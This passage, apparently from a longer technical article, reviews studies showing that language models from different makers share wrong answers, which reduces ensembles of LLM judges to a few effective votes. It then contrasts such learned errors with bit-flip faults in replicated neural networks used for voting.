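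Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

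Some of this agreement comes from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If k models have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

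k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

votes. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. The limit resembles the one in the beta-factor model, where more replicas do not help against shared flips.

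Some items in the task are ambiguous, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so the models may share a reasonable reading that most people reject. But two other studies found similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes on three tasks of this kind. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth about 2.6 votes when checking product data. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using models from different families helps somewhat.

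In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to choose models. They measured how similar the texts of 38 models were by compressing them together, and compared this with the models' shared errors on ten other tests. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote.

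### Learned errors and flipped bits

These correlations concern errors that the models learned in training. Identical replicas share all such errors. A fingerprint check cannot detect them because the weights are exactly as the developer left them, and reloading the model brings back the same errors. A bit flip changes the weights after training, usually in one replica, and can be repaired from a correct copy.

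Shared learned errors therefore do little harm to a vote that guards against flips, and identical copies are the better choice when only one replica is faulty. Suppose a flip makes one of three digit networks useless. If the other two are the convolutional pair that Doran and Reif tested, they agree on the right answer for 99.33% of the pictures. If all three were copies of the better network, the two intact ones would agree on the right answer for 99.58%, and the software could also repair the third exactly.

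Different networks have an advantage over identical copies if a fault hits the same memory positions in every replica. Identical copies would all give the same wrong answers. Different networks hold unrelated weights at those positions, so they would probably disagree after the fault. The operator would then know that something is wrong, though the vote might not produce the right answer. Neither NAPER's tests nor Doran and Reif's included such a fault.

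A large service could combine the two by using identical replicas for ordinary work and a different, perhaps smaller, network to answer a sample of the same requests. If the rate of disagreement rose, the operator would check all the replicas against the reference copy. This would take much less computation than running several different networks on every request, but it could still miss small changes in behaviour.
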